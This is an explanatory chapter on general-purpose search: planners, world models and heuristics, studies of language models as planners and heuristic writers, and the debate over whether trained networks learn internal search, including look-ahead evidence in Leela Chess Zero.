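A search procedure can only plan with the states and actions in its world model, however far ahead it looks. For example, the parcel robot's table lists doors, so if builders install a lift, A* can't use it until somebody adds it to the table. A search is therefore only as general as its world model, so it matters where that model comes from.

Programmers build the domain into a chess engine. The code contains the moves of every piece and much else that relies on those moves, such as the value of a knight. Someone would have to rewrite parts of the program to make it play a variant in which pawns can also move backwards.

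Other programs receive the domain as an input, just as A* receives its destination. Given a formal description of the objects and actions, the same code can plan lift journeys or parcel deliveries. But a person still has to understand each domain well enough to write that description.

Someone who starts a new job isn't given such a description. They work out what they can do, and what their actions lead to, from experience and from what colleagues tell them. A procedure with this ability would form its own world model and then search in it.

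### The General Problem Solver

In the late 1950s, Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon began work on a program called the General Problem Solver, or GPS. According to UT Austin's *General Problem Solver (GPS)*, they wanted a single method that would work in new areas once people had supplied the facts about each one. These facts included the possible states, the start and the goal, the operators (actions), and a table of connections, which matched each kind of difference between two states with the operators that might reduce it.

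GPS used means-ends analysis. It compared the current state with the goal, picked out a difference and looked up an operator that might reduce it. If the operator's conditions didn't hold yet, GPS made meeting them a subgoal and tackled it in the same way.

In one of its tasks, a monkey stands at the door of a room, with a box by the window and bananas hanging out of reach in the middle. The analysis goes roughly like this:

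1. The monkey's hand is empty and should hold the bananas. The table matches this difference with grabbing them, which requires the box to be under the bananas and the monkey to be on the box.
2. The box is in the wrong place. The table matches this with pushing it, which requires the monkey to be beside it.
3. The monkey is in the wrong place. The table matches this with walking, which has no conditions, so the plan begins with a walk to the window.
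4. GPS returns to the operators it had put aside. The monkey pushes the box to the middle, climbs onto it and grabs the bananas.

Two conditions fail in step 1, and the order in which GPS deals with them matters. If it put the monkey on the box first, the monkey would have to climb down again to push the box. People therefore also ranked the differences for GPS by how hard they were to remove, so that it would start with the harder ones.

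George Ernst and Newell tested the program's breadth in their 1969 book *GPS: A Case Study in Generality and Problem Solving*. They gave it eleven kinds of task, including symbolic integration, proving theorems in logic, parsing sentences, completing letter series, the Tower of Hanoi and measuring water with jugs. This was a wide range for a single program, although each task was small.

The people who wrote the problem descriptions did much of the problem-solving themselves. In the monkey-and-bananas problem, suppose the monkey can be on the box or in any of three places on the floor, the box can be in any of the three places, and the monkey's hand is either empty or full. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 states, few enough for a blind search to check quickly. The hard part for a real animal is realising that a box can serve as a step, and whoever put "climb onto the box" on the list of operators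 had already solved that part.

Ernst and Newell also used the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on a bank where there are any missionaries. A description that records the bank for each of the six people and the boat has 2⁷ = 128 states. Individual identities do not matter, so a description can instead record the number of missionaries and cannibals on one bank and the position of the boat, which gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 states. GPS had no way to choose the smaller description itself, or to decide that there is no bridge and that nobody can swim, so a person had to make these decisions before the search began.

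### Describing a domain to a planner

Many modern planners read descriptions written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a common notation with the same kind of preconditions and effects as STRIPS. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (Chen, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) gives a delivery example. A domain file lists the types of object (vehicles, locations, packages), the relations that can hold between them, and the actions. To pick up a package, for example, a vehicle must be at the same location and have enough spare capacity for the package's weight. Afterwards the package is in the vehicle instead of at the location, and the vehicle has less spare capacity. A separate problem file names the specific trucks and packages and gives their starting locations and the goal.

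In this notation, the robot's building needs only one action: if the robot is in room a and there is a door between a and b, it can go to b. That covers all 236 ways of going through a door. A user can add a lift by writing a few more lines of the description, without changing the planner's code. GPS relied on a table from its users, but many modern planners work out their own heuristics from the description.

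PDDL still limits which domains a planner can handle. In basic PDDL, often called classical planning, the planner has complete information about the state, and every action has exactly one result. That suits the parcel errand, but not a card game. The planner also takes the description as given, so if the author forgot the lift, the planner can't discover it. Other researchers have built systems that produce PDDL from ordinary text, images or interaction with an environment, and Chen and colleagues say this needs little human help. A planner combined with such a system comes closer to forming its own world model.

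### Language models against planners

A language model can read PDDL too, although nobody built it as a planner. Until recently, language models were bad at planning. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, updated in May 2026) compared several of them with leading planners on 360 newly generated tasks, 45 for each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition.

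The models received the domain and task files, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. They had one attempt per task and couldn't use tools such as a code interpreter. A separate program checked every plan, and any valid plan counted, however long. The planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, and the best planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 205, about as many as LAMA, an older planner that researchers often use for comparison. GPT-4.1 had solved only 20, and GPT-3.5 none.

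| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names scrambled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld (restacking blocks) | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (robots painting a floor) | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (taking passengers by lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes on a grid) | 22 | 15 | 14 |
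| Spanner (collecting spanners to tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 234 | 245 | 231 |

The overall lead depends on which domains are included. Without Childsnack, Scorpion Maidu would be ahead by ten tasks. A user who knew in advance which of the study's three planners was best for each domain could have solved 253 tasks.

According to Corrêa and colleagues, language models do particularly well in domains where the actions follow a repetitive pattern, such as Childsnack and Spanner. In Spanner, the solver only has to pick up every spanner on the way to the nuts. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put all the blocks on the table and then built the required stacks. This method moves each block at most twice and needs hardly any search, even with hundreds of blocks. The plans can be very long (GPT-5 found one of 1,729 steps in Miconic), but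 as with the Tower of Hanoi, length alone is a poor measure of how much a solver searched.

In Sokoban, a box can be pushed but not pulled, so a careless push into a corner can make the task impossible. A solver therefore has to compare alternatives before committing to a move. The planner solved 22 Sokoban tasks and the language model solved 15. These results are stronger evidence that a language model can read an unfamiliar task and produce a valid plan than that it searches as well as a planner.

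The models also needed far more computing power. The planners ran on a single processor core and, when they could solve a task, typically did so within seconds. DeepSeek-R1, another of the models, requires more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-processor memory, over 125 times the planners' memory limit. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the models used several orders of magnitude more energy. They still consider classical planners decisively better at finding the shortest plans.

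### Scrambling the names

A planner uses only the structure of its files, so it would work just as well if every name in them were meaningless. A language model can also use what the words mean. From "truck", "load" and "drive", it can predict the steps of a delivery before reading any preconditions.

To measure how much this helps, Corrêa and colleagues replaced the names of all actions, relations and objects with random strings. The number of tasks solved fell from 245 to 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 205 to 152 for GPT-5, and from 157 to 93 for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4.1 no longer solved any. Gemini's chains of thought also became much longer, and some reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

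Scrambling the words in a problem leaves its structure intact, so a model may still recognise a familiar domain. Gemini's written reasoning showed that it regularly identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport despite the random strings, but never the other four domains. With scrambling, it lost seven tasks in total in the four domains it never identified and a net seven in the four it did. If its success had depended on recognition, it should have lost many more in the domains it never identified.

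That is good evidence against simple recall of named domains, but a model can apply a familiar method without naming the domain it comes from. Although the tasks were new, all eight domains had appeared in a public competition, and Blocksworld is decades old. Domains invented for the test would have been a stricter check on generality.

More surprisingly, Chen and colleagues found that scrambling sometimes improved results. They had language models write a Python program for each domain, which then solved the individual problems, and they rewrote facts such as "(at dog kitchen)" as "(p2 o1 o3)". They say more experiments are needed to establish whether the models were reasoning about the symbols.

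### Forming and using new models

In the planning experiments, people wrote the domain descriptions. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI safety, argues in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023) that a general planner must be able to work without such descriptions. The world is too large to fit in any mind, so a planner has to use simplified concepts such as "market" or "strategy". These concepts follow different rules from the things they summarise, much as a ball behaves differently from the particles in it. Nobody can list in advance every concept a planner will need, so it must be able to represent and use structures it has never encountered.

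In the comments below the essay, Ruthenis divides this into two requirements. The system needs a mechanism that can build a model of any new environment, and a planning algorithm that can use any model the mechanism builds without practising first. He reserves the term "general intelligence" for the planning algorithm, which he thinks a system either has or lacks.

The parcel errand shows why a new model is not enough. Suppose a tunnel opens between N19 and N33 and counts as one door. The robot could now get from N20 to N32 through three doors, by going west to N19, taking the tunnel and coming back one room. If the robot follows the policy of 80 fixed rules, adding the tunnel to its map changes nothing, since the rule for N20 still sends it east. A* with straight-line distance also misses the tunnel. The step to N19 scores 14, so A* never searches beyond it and returns the old plan through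 twelve doors. Straight-line distance never overestimated the number of doors left before the tunnel opened, but now it does. Breadth-first search finds the tunnel route immediately, because it works whether or not connected rooms are neighbours.

Ruthenis's example is a person who has forgotten everything about noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). They are told the rules and have an hour to prepare for a few games against a machine that moves at random. Ruthenis expects the person to win easily. He thinks they would start by analysing the rules and notice that the centre is a good square before playing even an imaginary game. They could work this out from the rules because the centre lies on four of the eight winning lines, a corner on three and any other square on two.

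Ruthenis doubted that the language models of 2023 could do anything similar. If a prompt defines the made-up word "vulpnftj" as −1, a model can work out 3 + vulpnftj. He regards this as filling in a blank in a ready-made method for arithmetic. With enough ready-made methods, some of them very abstract, a model could deal with almost any prompt without forming a new concept.

But people may rely mostly on ready-made concepts. The commenter cfoster0 argued that humans owe their abilities to language and culture, which let each generation add to a shared stock of ideas. In this view, other animals also form abstractions and plan with them, but have much less to build on. The person in the noughts-and-crosses example would still know other board games and understand taking turns and blocking an opponent, so they might only need to recombine these ideas. The commenter added that programmers have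 combined planning algorithms with general-purpose computers for decades without producing the leap in ability that Ruthenis's two requirements might suggest.

Ruthenis replied that culture itself depends on the ability to plan with new abstractions, since a concept is useless to someone who can't do anything with it. He also pointed out that people haven't yet found anything they can't model at all. Another reader asked how we would know, because someone who couldn't represent a thing might never notice it was missing.

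The two positions lead to different predictions mainly for domains unlike anything in the stock of concepts, and such domains are hard to find on purpose. Ruthenis conceded that success at a newly invented game would prove little, because the game might be similar enough to familiar ones to be won with a mixture of known strategies.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of newly invented games without instructions. The player sees a screen, chooses an action each turn, and has to discover the rules and the goal. This makes it a harder test of generality than the planning tasks, whose files state the rules and the goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), people can solve all of the games. The score depends on whether the player succeeds and how few actions it needs. The human comparison comes from about 500 members of the public, whom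 the organisers did not select for skill at puzzles.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game, and 99.9 per cent with a harness that uses OpenAI's own methods of managing context. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. OpenAI's methods preserve the model's internal reasoning state from one request to the next and condense long conversations.

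| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's context management |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The fair comparison with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is 62.7 per cent against 7.8 per cent, because Sol was tested with the standard harness, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. That is a very large improvement, though smaller than the one implied by some early coverage, which compared Sol's 7.8 per cent with the 99.9 per cent.

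Astra's notes suggest that it built world models and planned with them. For each game, it invented a compact notation to record where objects were, what the controls did and sequences of moves, such as extending one mechanism, retracting another and then shortening the first. With OpenAI's context management and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 per cent of levels. This comparison counts only actions in the game, not the thinking between them, and a model can work through many possibilities before it acts again.

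In a separate set-up, Astra could also write and run code. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it wrote a route-finder, then added programs to handle combat, predict the patrols' movements, and compare those predictions with what happened. In effect, it wrote its own domain description and a search to go with it.

This is close to what Ruthenis asked for, but his objection to new games applies here too. Mazes, guards and patrols are common in existing games, so Astra may have recognised a familiar type of game and adjusted a known method. The games are also simpler than most situations people plan for. ARC Prize notes that the rules and goals are fixed and that every action has a predictable result. It does not claim that Astra's score amounts to human-level general intelligence.

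The score doesn't measure search alone, either. ARC Prize lists four abilities that the games require: exploring, modelling what happens, working out the goal, and planning and carrying out the plan. Suppose, for simplicity, that the score were a plain success rate and that the four abilities failed independently. A score of 62.7 per cent could then mean that each worked 89 per cent of the time (0.89⁴ ≈ 0.627), that planning worked 62.7 per cent of the time and the other three always worked, or that planning always worked and exploration often failed.

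Memory affects all four. Astra scored higher with OpenAI's context management and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. Much of its trouble in the standard harness must therefore have come from losing information between requests. The scores don't show whether it lost the rules it had discovered, its record of what it had tried, or a half-finished plan.

An experimenter could separate these abilities by supplying them one at a time. If a model received the full rules and the goal at the start, any remaining failures would come from planning, execution or memory. The experimenter could also give a classical planner the rules that the model had worked out for itself. If the planner won games that the model had lost, the model's rules must have been good enough, and it lost because of how it used them.

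## Efficiency in unfamiliar problems

A blind search can start on a new game knowing only the rules, but it is far too slow for most large problems. Heuristics make search much faster, but people usually design them for one kind of problem. Rohin Shah points out that a trained system limited to 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans, so he expects most of the effort to go into choosing which plans to consider. A general-purpose procedure has to make that choice well on problems that nobody has prepared it for.

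### Running every program

In 1973 Leonid Levin described a procedure, now known as universal search, that needs no heuristic. It tries every possible program and works on any problem for which a computer can check a proposed answer. In round k, it runs every program of up to k bits and checks any output. A program of ℓ bits gets 2^(k − ℓ) steps, so its limit doubles each round.

Suppose a program of ℓ bits solves the problem in t steps, including the check. Universal search allows it t steps in the first round where 2^(k − ℓ) is at least t, so 2ᵏ is less than 2 × 2^ℓ × t. If no program is the beginning of another, round k takes at most 2ᵏ steps and all the rounds together take less than twice that. Universal search therefore finishes within

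4 × 2^ℓ × t

steps, ignoring the overhead of switching between programs. The factor depends on the length of the program and not on the size of the problem. If a fast method of factoring exists, universal search is already a fast method of factoring, up to a constant.

The constant makes it useless in practice. For a program of 100 bits, about the length of twelve characters of text, the constant is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer that runs a billion steps a second would need 40 trillion years to run that many steps, even if the program itself finished in one step.

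A program's length also depends on the programming language. If a language can express a good route-finder in 10 bits, 2^ℓ is only 1,024. Someone who knows which methods tend to work can therefore make universal search much faster by choosing a language in which those methods have short programs.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a result that seems to rule out good general methods altogether. An objective function gives every candidate a score. Averaged over all possible objective functions, any two methods that never test the same candidate twice perform equally well. For methods A and B and any sequence of scores v₁, …, vₘ from the first m tests,

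Σ P(v₁, …, vₘ | f, A) = Σ P(v₁, …, vₘ | f, B)

where both sums run over all functions f.

Suppose three closed rooms may each contain a parcel, which gives eight possible arrangements. One robot opens room 1 and then room 2. Another opens room 3, then opens room 1 if it found a parcel and room 2 if it didn't. Each robot finds at least one parcel in six of the eight arrangements. Whatever a robot has seen, any unopened room contains a parcel in half of the remaining arrangements, so a robot can't use what it has seen to choose a better room.

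The theorem assumes that there are finitely many candidates and scores, that every function counts equally, and that a method learns about the function only by testing candidates. It measures performance only by the scores found, not by computing time.

Weighting every function equally is a very strong assumption. If each of the building's 80 rooms has a score from 1 to 100, there are 10¹⁶⁰ possible functions. Suppose the scores on either side of a door differ by at most 1, as distances to a parcel do. A walk along the north row and back along the south row passes through every room, and each room after the first has at most three possible scores, so at most 100 × 3⁷⁹, or about 5 × 10³⁹, functions meet this condition. An equal average therefore gives almost no weight to functions with even this much order, and nearly all the others are noise.

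The breadth score B from the second section can give most of its weight to problems that people meet. A method can do well on those in exchange for doing worse on noise. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley (2001) showed that the equality in average performance between search methods holds for a set of functions, equally weighted, exactly when shuffling the scores among the candidates never produces a function outside the set. Distances in a building fail this test, because a shuffle could put a room that is 30 doors from the parcel right next to it.

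A* also differs from the methods in the theorem because it reads the table of doors, so it can learn something about a room before testing it.

### Dropping the walls

Wentworth's main example of a general way to produce heuristics is problem relaxation. The solver ignores some of the constraints, solves the easier problem that remains, and uses the result as a guide to the original. The robot's straight-line estimate comes from a relaxation like this:

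1. List the constraints. The robot can't pass through walls, so it has to use the doors, and each door takes it one room-width at a cost of 1.
2. Drop the walls. The robot can now move in any direction, at a cost of 1 per room-width.
3. Solve the easier problem. The best route is a straight line, which takes one formula and no search. It has length 12 from N20 and √(12² + 1²) ≈ 12.04 from S20.
4. Put the walls back and use these lengths as the estimates h(n) in A*.

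Removing the walls keeps every route through the doors available at the same cost and only adds more routes. The lowest-cost route in this relaxed problem therefore can't cost more than the lowest-cost route in the original, so h(n) never exceeds the true remaining cost. Researchers call such an estimate admissible, and A* needs one to guarantee a lowest-cost plan.

The same reasoning explains why the tunnel between N19 and N33 made the straight-line estimate inadmissible. The tunnel added a real route that covers 14 room-widths but counts as only one door, and no route in the relaxed problem has a count that low. Locking doors only removes routes, so the estimate would stay admissible however many doors the builders locked.

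A designer can choose how many constraints to drop. If the robot still has to move from room to room but can assume a door between any two adjacent rooms, the estimate from S20 rises to 13, which is exact in this building. If the designer drops every constraint, the estimate is zero and the search becomes breadth-first. Keeping them all gives perfect estimates, but computing them means solving the original problem.

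Another kind of relaxation ignores part of the state. The five-parcel errand has about 279 billion states, but tracking only the robot and one parcel leaves 80 × 81 = 6,480. A planner can solve this smaller problem from every state and store the solution costs in a table called a pattern database. *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* (Phung, Drexler and colleagues, 2026) describes how planners combine several such tables without losing admissibility.

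Suppose one parcel is in N32, another is in N8, and the robot must bring both to N20, where it starts. Either parcel alone takes 24 doors, and both take 48. The larger of the two estimates is admissible but only half the true number of doors. Their sum is correct here, but if both parcels were in N32, it would still be 48, even though the robot could fetch both in one trip of 24 doors. Cost partitioning avoids this by splitting the cost of each action among the smaller problems. If the table for the N32 parcel counts only doors east of N20, and the table for the N8 parcel counts only the rest, the estimates add up to 48. This sum can never be too high, because no door counts twice.

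### Estimates from any description

A person decided to drop the walls, but a program can make that kind of choice too. Hoffmann and Nebel's planner FF (2001) relaxes any domain description in the same mechanical way. *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (Gestrin and Seipp, 2026) explains that FF ignores delete effects, the facts that an action makes false. FF then finds a plan for this easier problem and uses the plan's cost as its estimate.

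When the robot goes from N20 to N21, "robot in N21" becomes true and "robot in N20" becomes false. Without the delete effect, the robot counts as being in both rooms. Suppose it has to bring the parcel from N32 back to N20. It goes through twelve doors, picks up the parcel and can put it down in N20 at once, because "robot in N20" is still true. The relaxed plan has 14 actions, while the real one has 26.

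No action in the relaxed problem has to be repeated, so FF can find a relaxed plan quickly. Finding an optimal relaxed plan is NP-hard, so FF uses a reasonable one, and its estimate can be too high. A planner that uses this estimate therefore isn't guaranteed to find an optimal plan. But FF would have handled the tunnel, because once a user adds it to the description, the relaxed plan from N20 to N32 can use it and pass through only three doors.

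LAMA, which Richter and Westphal described in 2010, combines FF's estimate with a count of landmarks, facts that must become true at some point in every plan. For this errand, "robot in N32" and "robot holding the parcel" are landmarks. One way to test a fact is to remove every action that makes it true. If even the relaxed problem then has no solution, the fact is a landmark.

Gestrin and Seipp compared 19 existing heuristics on 720 tasks from eight domains. Each guided a greedy best-first search, which always continues from the state that looks closest to the goal. With 30 minutes per task, the FF heuristic solved 350 tasks and a blind heuristic solved 116. A heuristic that finds the lowest-cost relaxed plan solved only 214, mostly because it ran out of time. A more accurate estimate can therefore take more time to compute than it saves. This heuristic is more useful for finding lowest-cost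 plans, which earned no extra credit in this test.

### How much heuristics depend on the goal

FF computes new estimates for every task. Wentworth thinks a procedure can often reuse a heuristic, because heuristics tend to depend much more on the environment than on the goal. For example, choosing the time slot first helps someone with little free time to plan a meeting, a workout or a trip to the cinema, but it helps little if their calendar is empty, whatever they are planning.

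He gives two reasons. First, an environment has stable constraints, such as physical laws, human laws, and limited time and money, and the same few tend to be the bottleneck for many goals. Second, he expects distant parts of the world to affect one another mainly through a few summary quantities, because noise wipes out the details. For instance, a shop affects a customer across town mostly through its prices, stock and opening hours. A rule for dealing with such quantities is then useful for many goals.

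A chess evaluation trained for winning misleads a program that has to lose on purpose. For the quiet route, straight-line distance was still an admissible heuristic, but it did not account for occupied rooms. The goal "visit every room in the south row" has no single point to measure a distance to.

In each of these cases the form of the goal changed. Wentworth's claim holds better when goals share a form, such as reaching some room x, because one formula can take x as an input. Wentworth describes only a tendency, so exceptions don't refute the claim, but they limit how much a procedure can rely on old heuristics when it accepts a new kind of goal.

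### Stored solutions

Wentworth distinguishes heuristics from cached solutions, which are answers that a procedure stores for later use. Suppose the robot's charging point is in S10. Many errands include a trip there, so the robot can store the route from N20 and skip a search through 177,147 eleven-step plans. The stored route speeds up that part of the errand but doesn't help the robot decide which way to look for a parcel in N32. Since many goals require the same intermediate steps, Wentworth expects caching to be useful across many goals too.

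A mistake in a stored solution also has different consequences from a mistake in a heuristic. If someone locks a door on the stored route, the robot's plan fails unless it checks the route first. A bad heuristic makes A* slower or its plan worse, but every step is still possible because the search takes its steps from the world model. Stored solutions and heuristics aren't completely separate, since a pattern database stores solutions to a simplified problem and uses their lengths as a heuristic for the full one.

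### Heuristics written by language models

Language models can now write heuristics as program code. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used a prompt containing a domain's PDDL description, two of its training tasks, and example heuristics for two other domains. For each domain, they sent the prompt 25 times, tried the resulting Python functions on 99 training tasks, and kept the best one. They then tested it on 90 tasks that were usually much larger. In Blocksworld, for example, training tasks had at most 29 blocks and test tasks up to 488.

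The model only supplied the estimates. An ordinary greedy best-first search used them to find the plans, so every plan it returned was valid.

| Source of the estimates | Planner | Tasks solved (of 720) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Pyperplan (Python) | 120 |
| FF | Pyperplan (Python) | 243 |
| Code by DeepSeek R1 | Pyperplan (Python) | 373 |
| FF | Fast Downward (C++) | 295 |
| Best of six general heuristics, including FF | Fast Downward (C++) | 324 |
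| Statistical learning for each domain | Fast Downward (C++) | 371 |

Pyperplan is a slow teaching program, so its lead over the fast C++ planner is impressive. The code could be simple. For Blocksworld, it added 1 for each misplaced block and 2 for each block on top of it, so a misplaced block under three others counted as 7.

The method did badly in Floortile, where DeepSeek R1's heuristic solved 4 tasks and the FF heuristic solved 10 in the same planner. In Sokoban, DeepSeek R1's heuristic solved 30 tasks, while the best general heuristic in the C++ planner solved 43. Heuristics written by a small model distilled from DeepSeek R1 solved fewer tasks overall than FF, and nearly two thirds of the small model's programs crashed on every training task.

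*Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) describes an earlier method that inspired Corrêa and colleagues. The method expresses the task and the heuristic in the programming language Rust, so it can also handle problems that are difficult to write in PDDL. Phung and colleagues had a language model write programs that choose which facts to keep in pattern databases, so that the estimates are always admissible. Their heuristics solved 61 of 210 tasks, compared with 75 for the best standard method. The whole gap came from Miconic, the lift domain, where they solved 4 tasks and the standard method solved 20.

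In all these studies, the models wrote heuristics for domains they may have read about in training. Phung and colleagues suggest scrambling the names to find out how much that matters. The results show that a model can write a good heuristic for a given domain, but they are weaker evidence that it can do so for an unfamiliar one.

Gestrin and Seipp sought more general heuristics, meant for any domain. They had language models repeatedly rewrite heuristics, selected the better versions on ten training domains, and tested them on eight others. The best one solved 368 of the 720 tasks, compared with 352 for the strongest existing heuristic. It was a variant of FF with extra penalties, although the models had started from a blind heuristic and were not shown FF. Gestrin and Seipp conclude that the models had memorised FF. They chose this heuristic from a study of 18 runs because of its performance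 on the test tasks, so its lead of 16 tasks may be partly due to selection.

### Learning on small problems and solving large ones

A procedure can also learn a heuristic from its own searches. In *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026) trained a separate neural network for each of ten domains. At first, a version of A* searched small problems with uninformed estimates. Whenever a search found a solution, the network learned how many steps remained from each point along it. The improved estimates guided the next searches.

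The researchers tested each network both without search, choosing the action with the best score at every step, and as a guide for a search limited to 10,000 expanded states or one hour. The table gives the percentage of 90 test tasks solved.

| Domain | Network without search | Network with search | LAMA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld | 100 | 79 | 61 |
| Spanner | 100 | 27 | 33 |
| Transport | 73 | 57 | 77 |
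| Floortile | 20 | 28 | 13 |
| Sokoban | 14 | 32 | 44 |
| Rovers | 24 | 11 | 79 |
| Satellite | 61 | 33 | 100 |
| Average of all ten domains | 62.0 | 47.1 | 62.5 |

Search helped in Sokoban and Floortile but made results worse in the other eight domains. One reason is that some tasks have too many actions. The largest Childsnack task has 46,703,541 possible actions in its first state, so a search can't make progress unless it ignores nearly all of them. Another reason is that the networks were better at ranking the actions in one state than at comparing different states. A robot that doesn't search only has to pick the best door in its current room, but A* must also compare doors in different rooms, such as N24 and S18.

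To compare the heuristics themselves, Aichmüller and colleagues ran FF's estimate in the same search with the same limits. The learned heuristic did better in five domains and FF in the other five. They attribute the failures in Rovers and Satellite to the type of network they used, which can't distinguish certain situations.

The training searches on the 24-puzzle, a five-by-five version of the Fifteen Puzzle, never found a solution, so the network had nothing to learn from and solved none of the 1,000 test puzzles. Two earlier methods had solved all of them, partly because they allowed longer searches after each failure. A procedure that learns only from its own solutions has to solve at least one problem in a new domain before its heuristic can improve.

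### The price of generality

Each of those networks works only in its own domain. *GADAR* (Mangannavar, Dugar and Tadepalli, 2026) presents a single network that takes the domain description as an input and chooses actions without searching. The description leaves out all names, so the network recognises a fact or an action by its role, such as which actions need the fact and which produce it. Picking up and dropping a ball therefore has a similar description to boarding and leaving a lift.

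Mangannavar and colleagues trained the network on seven of eight domains and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each domain. In the domains it had trained on, the network solved 58.3 per cent of tasks, nearly as many as separate networks for each domain (59.3 per cent). In new domains its average fell to 22.6 per cent, compared with 3.3 per cent for random choices. The researchers suspect that the network struggles where actions have the same structure but different purposes, as with those for lorries and aeroplanes in a logistics domain.

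Planners are general but have to search, while learned policies are fast but specialised. *GenePlan* (Murray, Dervovic and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach, using a language model to write and improve a Python program for each domain that produces plans directly. These programs took 0.49 seconds per task on average and scored 0.91 for plan quality, while leading planners with a 30-minute limit scored 0.93. But as Gestrin and Seipp note, such programs can't extend to tasks that have no simple strategy. Search guided by a heuristic might still solve those tasks.

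### Whether general search must make its own heuristics

Wentworth's definition of general-purpose search includes no time limit. With unlimited time and memory, breadth-first search would meet this definition without heuristics for any goal its world model can express. On this reading, the ability to produce heuristics makes general search useful, but search can be general without it.

The breadth score B has a time limit, so it depends partly on how efficiently a procedure searches. With a 30-minute limit and equal weight for each of the 720 tasks in Gestrin and Seipp's test, greedy search scores 0.16 with the blind heuristic and 0.49 with FF. Both versions accept the same goals and run the same search, but FF's automatic estimates triple the share of goals reached in time.

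A time limit is reasonable because many goals include one. The man in Wentworth's example had two days to find housing for thirteen people, and a plan found on the third day would have failed. For goals like this, a general procedure must be efficient on unfamiliar problems. Heuristics can save time, but so can good subgoals, stored solutions and direct strategies. Producing heuristics is therefore better seen as one means to general search than as part of its definition, although researchers have tested it on a wider range of planning problems than any other means.

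## Limited search found inside trained networks

The networks that Aichmüller and colleagues trained often solved more tasks alone than with a search program. A network that does well alone may have learned to search internally or learned good rules of thumb. People who work on AI safety argued about which to expect before anyone had much evidence from inside a capable network.

### Why training might produce search

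Hubinger and colleagues argued that search is a compact way to store a complicated policy. They expected training to favour simple methods, and a short program that works out good actions can replace a long list of actions. Such a program can also learn the important features of its surroundings as it runs, so it needs less built-in knowledge. Wentworth thought this probably ruled out a large collection of habits, each triggered by its own situation, because a search with a simple objective would encode the same behaviour in less space.

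In *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, Vendrov replies that this argument accounts for a program's length but not its running time. One of the shortest ways to sort a list is to shuffle it at random until it is in order, which takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ shuffles on average for twenty different items. Programmers often prefer short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's. A network's designer instead fixes the amount of computation in advance, and training looks for the parameters that do best within that limit. Vendrov imagines a limit of 50 serial steps, each with 100 million multiplications and additions. Comparing candidates would use computation that the network could otherwise use for a better direct method.

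On the parcel errand, a stored rule gives the robot its next door in one step, whereas even A* has to extend twelve plans one after another. If a network has room for the rules but few serial steps, storing the rules is a better use of its capacity than searching.

The two sides also disagree about what kind of simplicity training favours. One commenter argued that more parameter settings correspond to simple behaviours, so training that starts from random settings is more likely to produce them. Vendrov answered that training favours functions that are small in a mathematical sense, which need not have short descriptions. For instance, in a network made of a single grid of numbers, most behaviours have no description shorter than the grid.

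Vendrov makes an exception for domains with few regularities, such as random mazes. Suppose builders brick up doors in the robot's building until only one route connects any two rooms. They can do this in about 2.2 × 10²² ways, so a network that faces a new layout each time can't store rules for all of them. If there is no shortcut for finding routes, search takes little computation compared with the alternatives, and the network could learn it because it is compact.

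Vendrov expected that the network inside AlphaZero did not search, but he was unsure because its training had taught it to imitate the results of a search. Researchers have since closely examined a network of the same kind in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero.

### Future moves inside a chess network

Leela's network gives each legal move a probability and estimates the result of the game. The full engine uses these outputs to guide a Monte Carlo tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the network looks ahead on its own. It studied the network without the tree search, so that each move was chosen in a single forward pass. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares.

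In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and a white rook moves to h4 on the third half-move, giving checkmate. If the network looks ahead, the information it holds about h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move.

The team started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. They used activation patching, which resembles the replacement test on the maze network. They changed one detail of the board, ran the network on the altered position, and copied the activations for one square in one layer into a run on the original position. They picked changes that affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's, because a simple rule of thumb probably wouldn't account for them.

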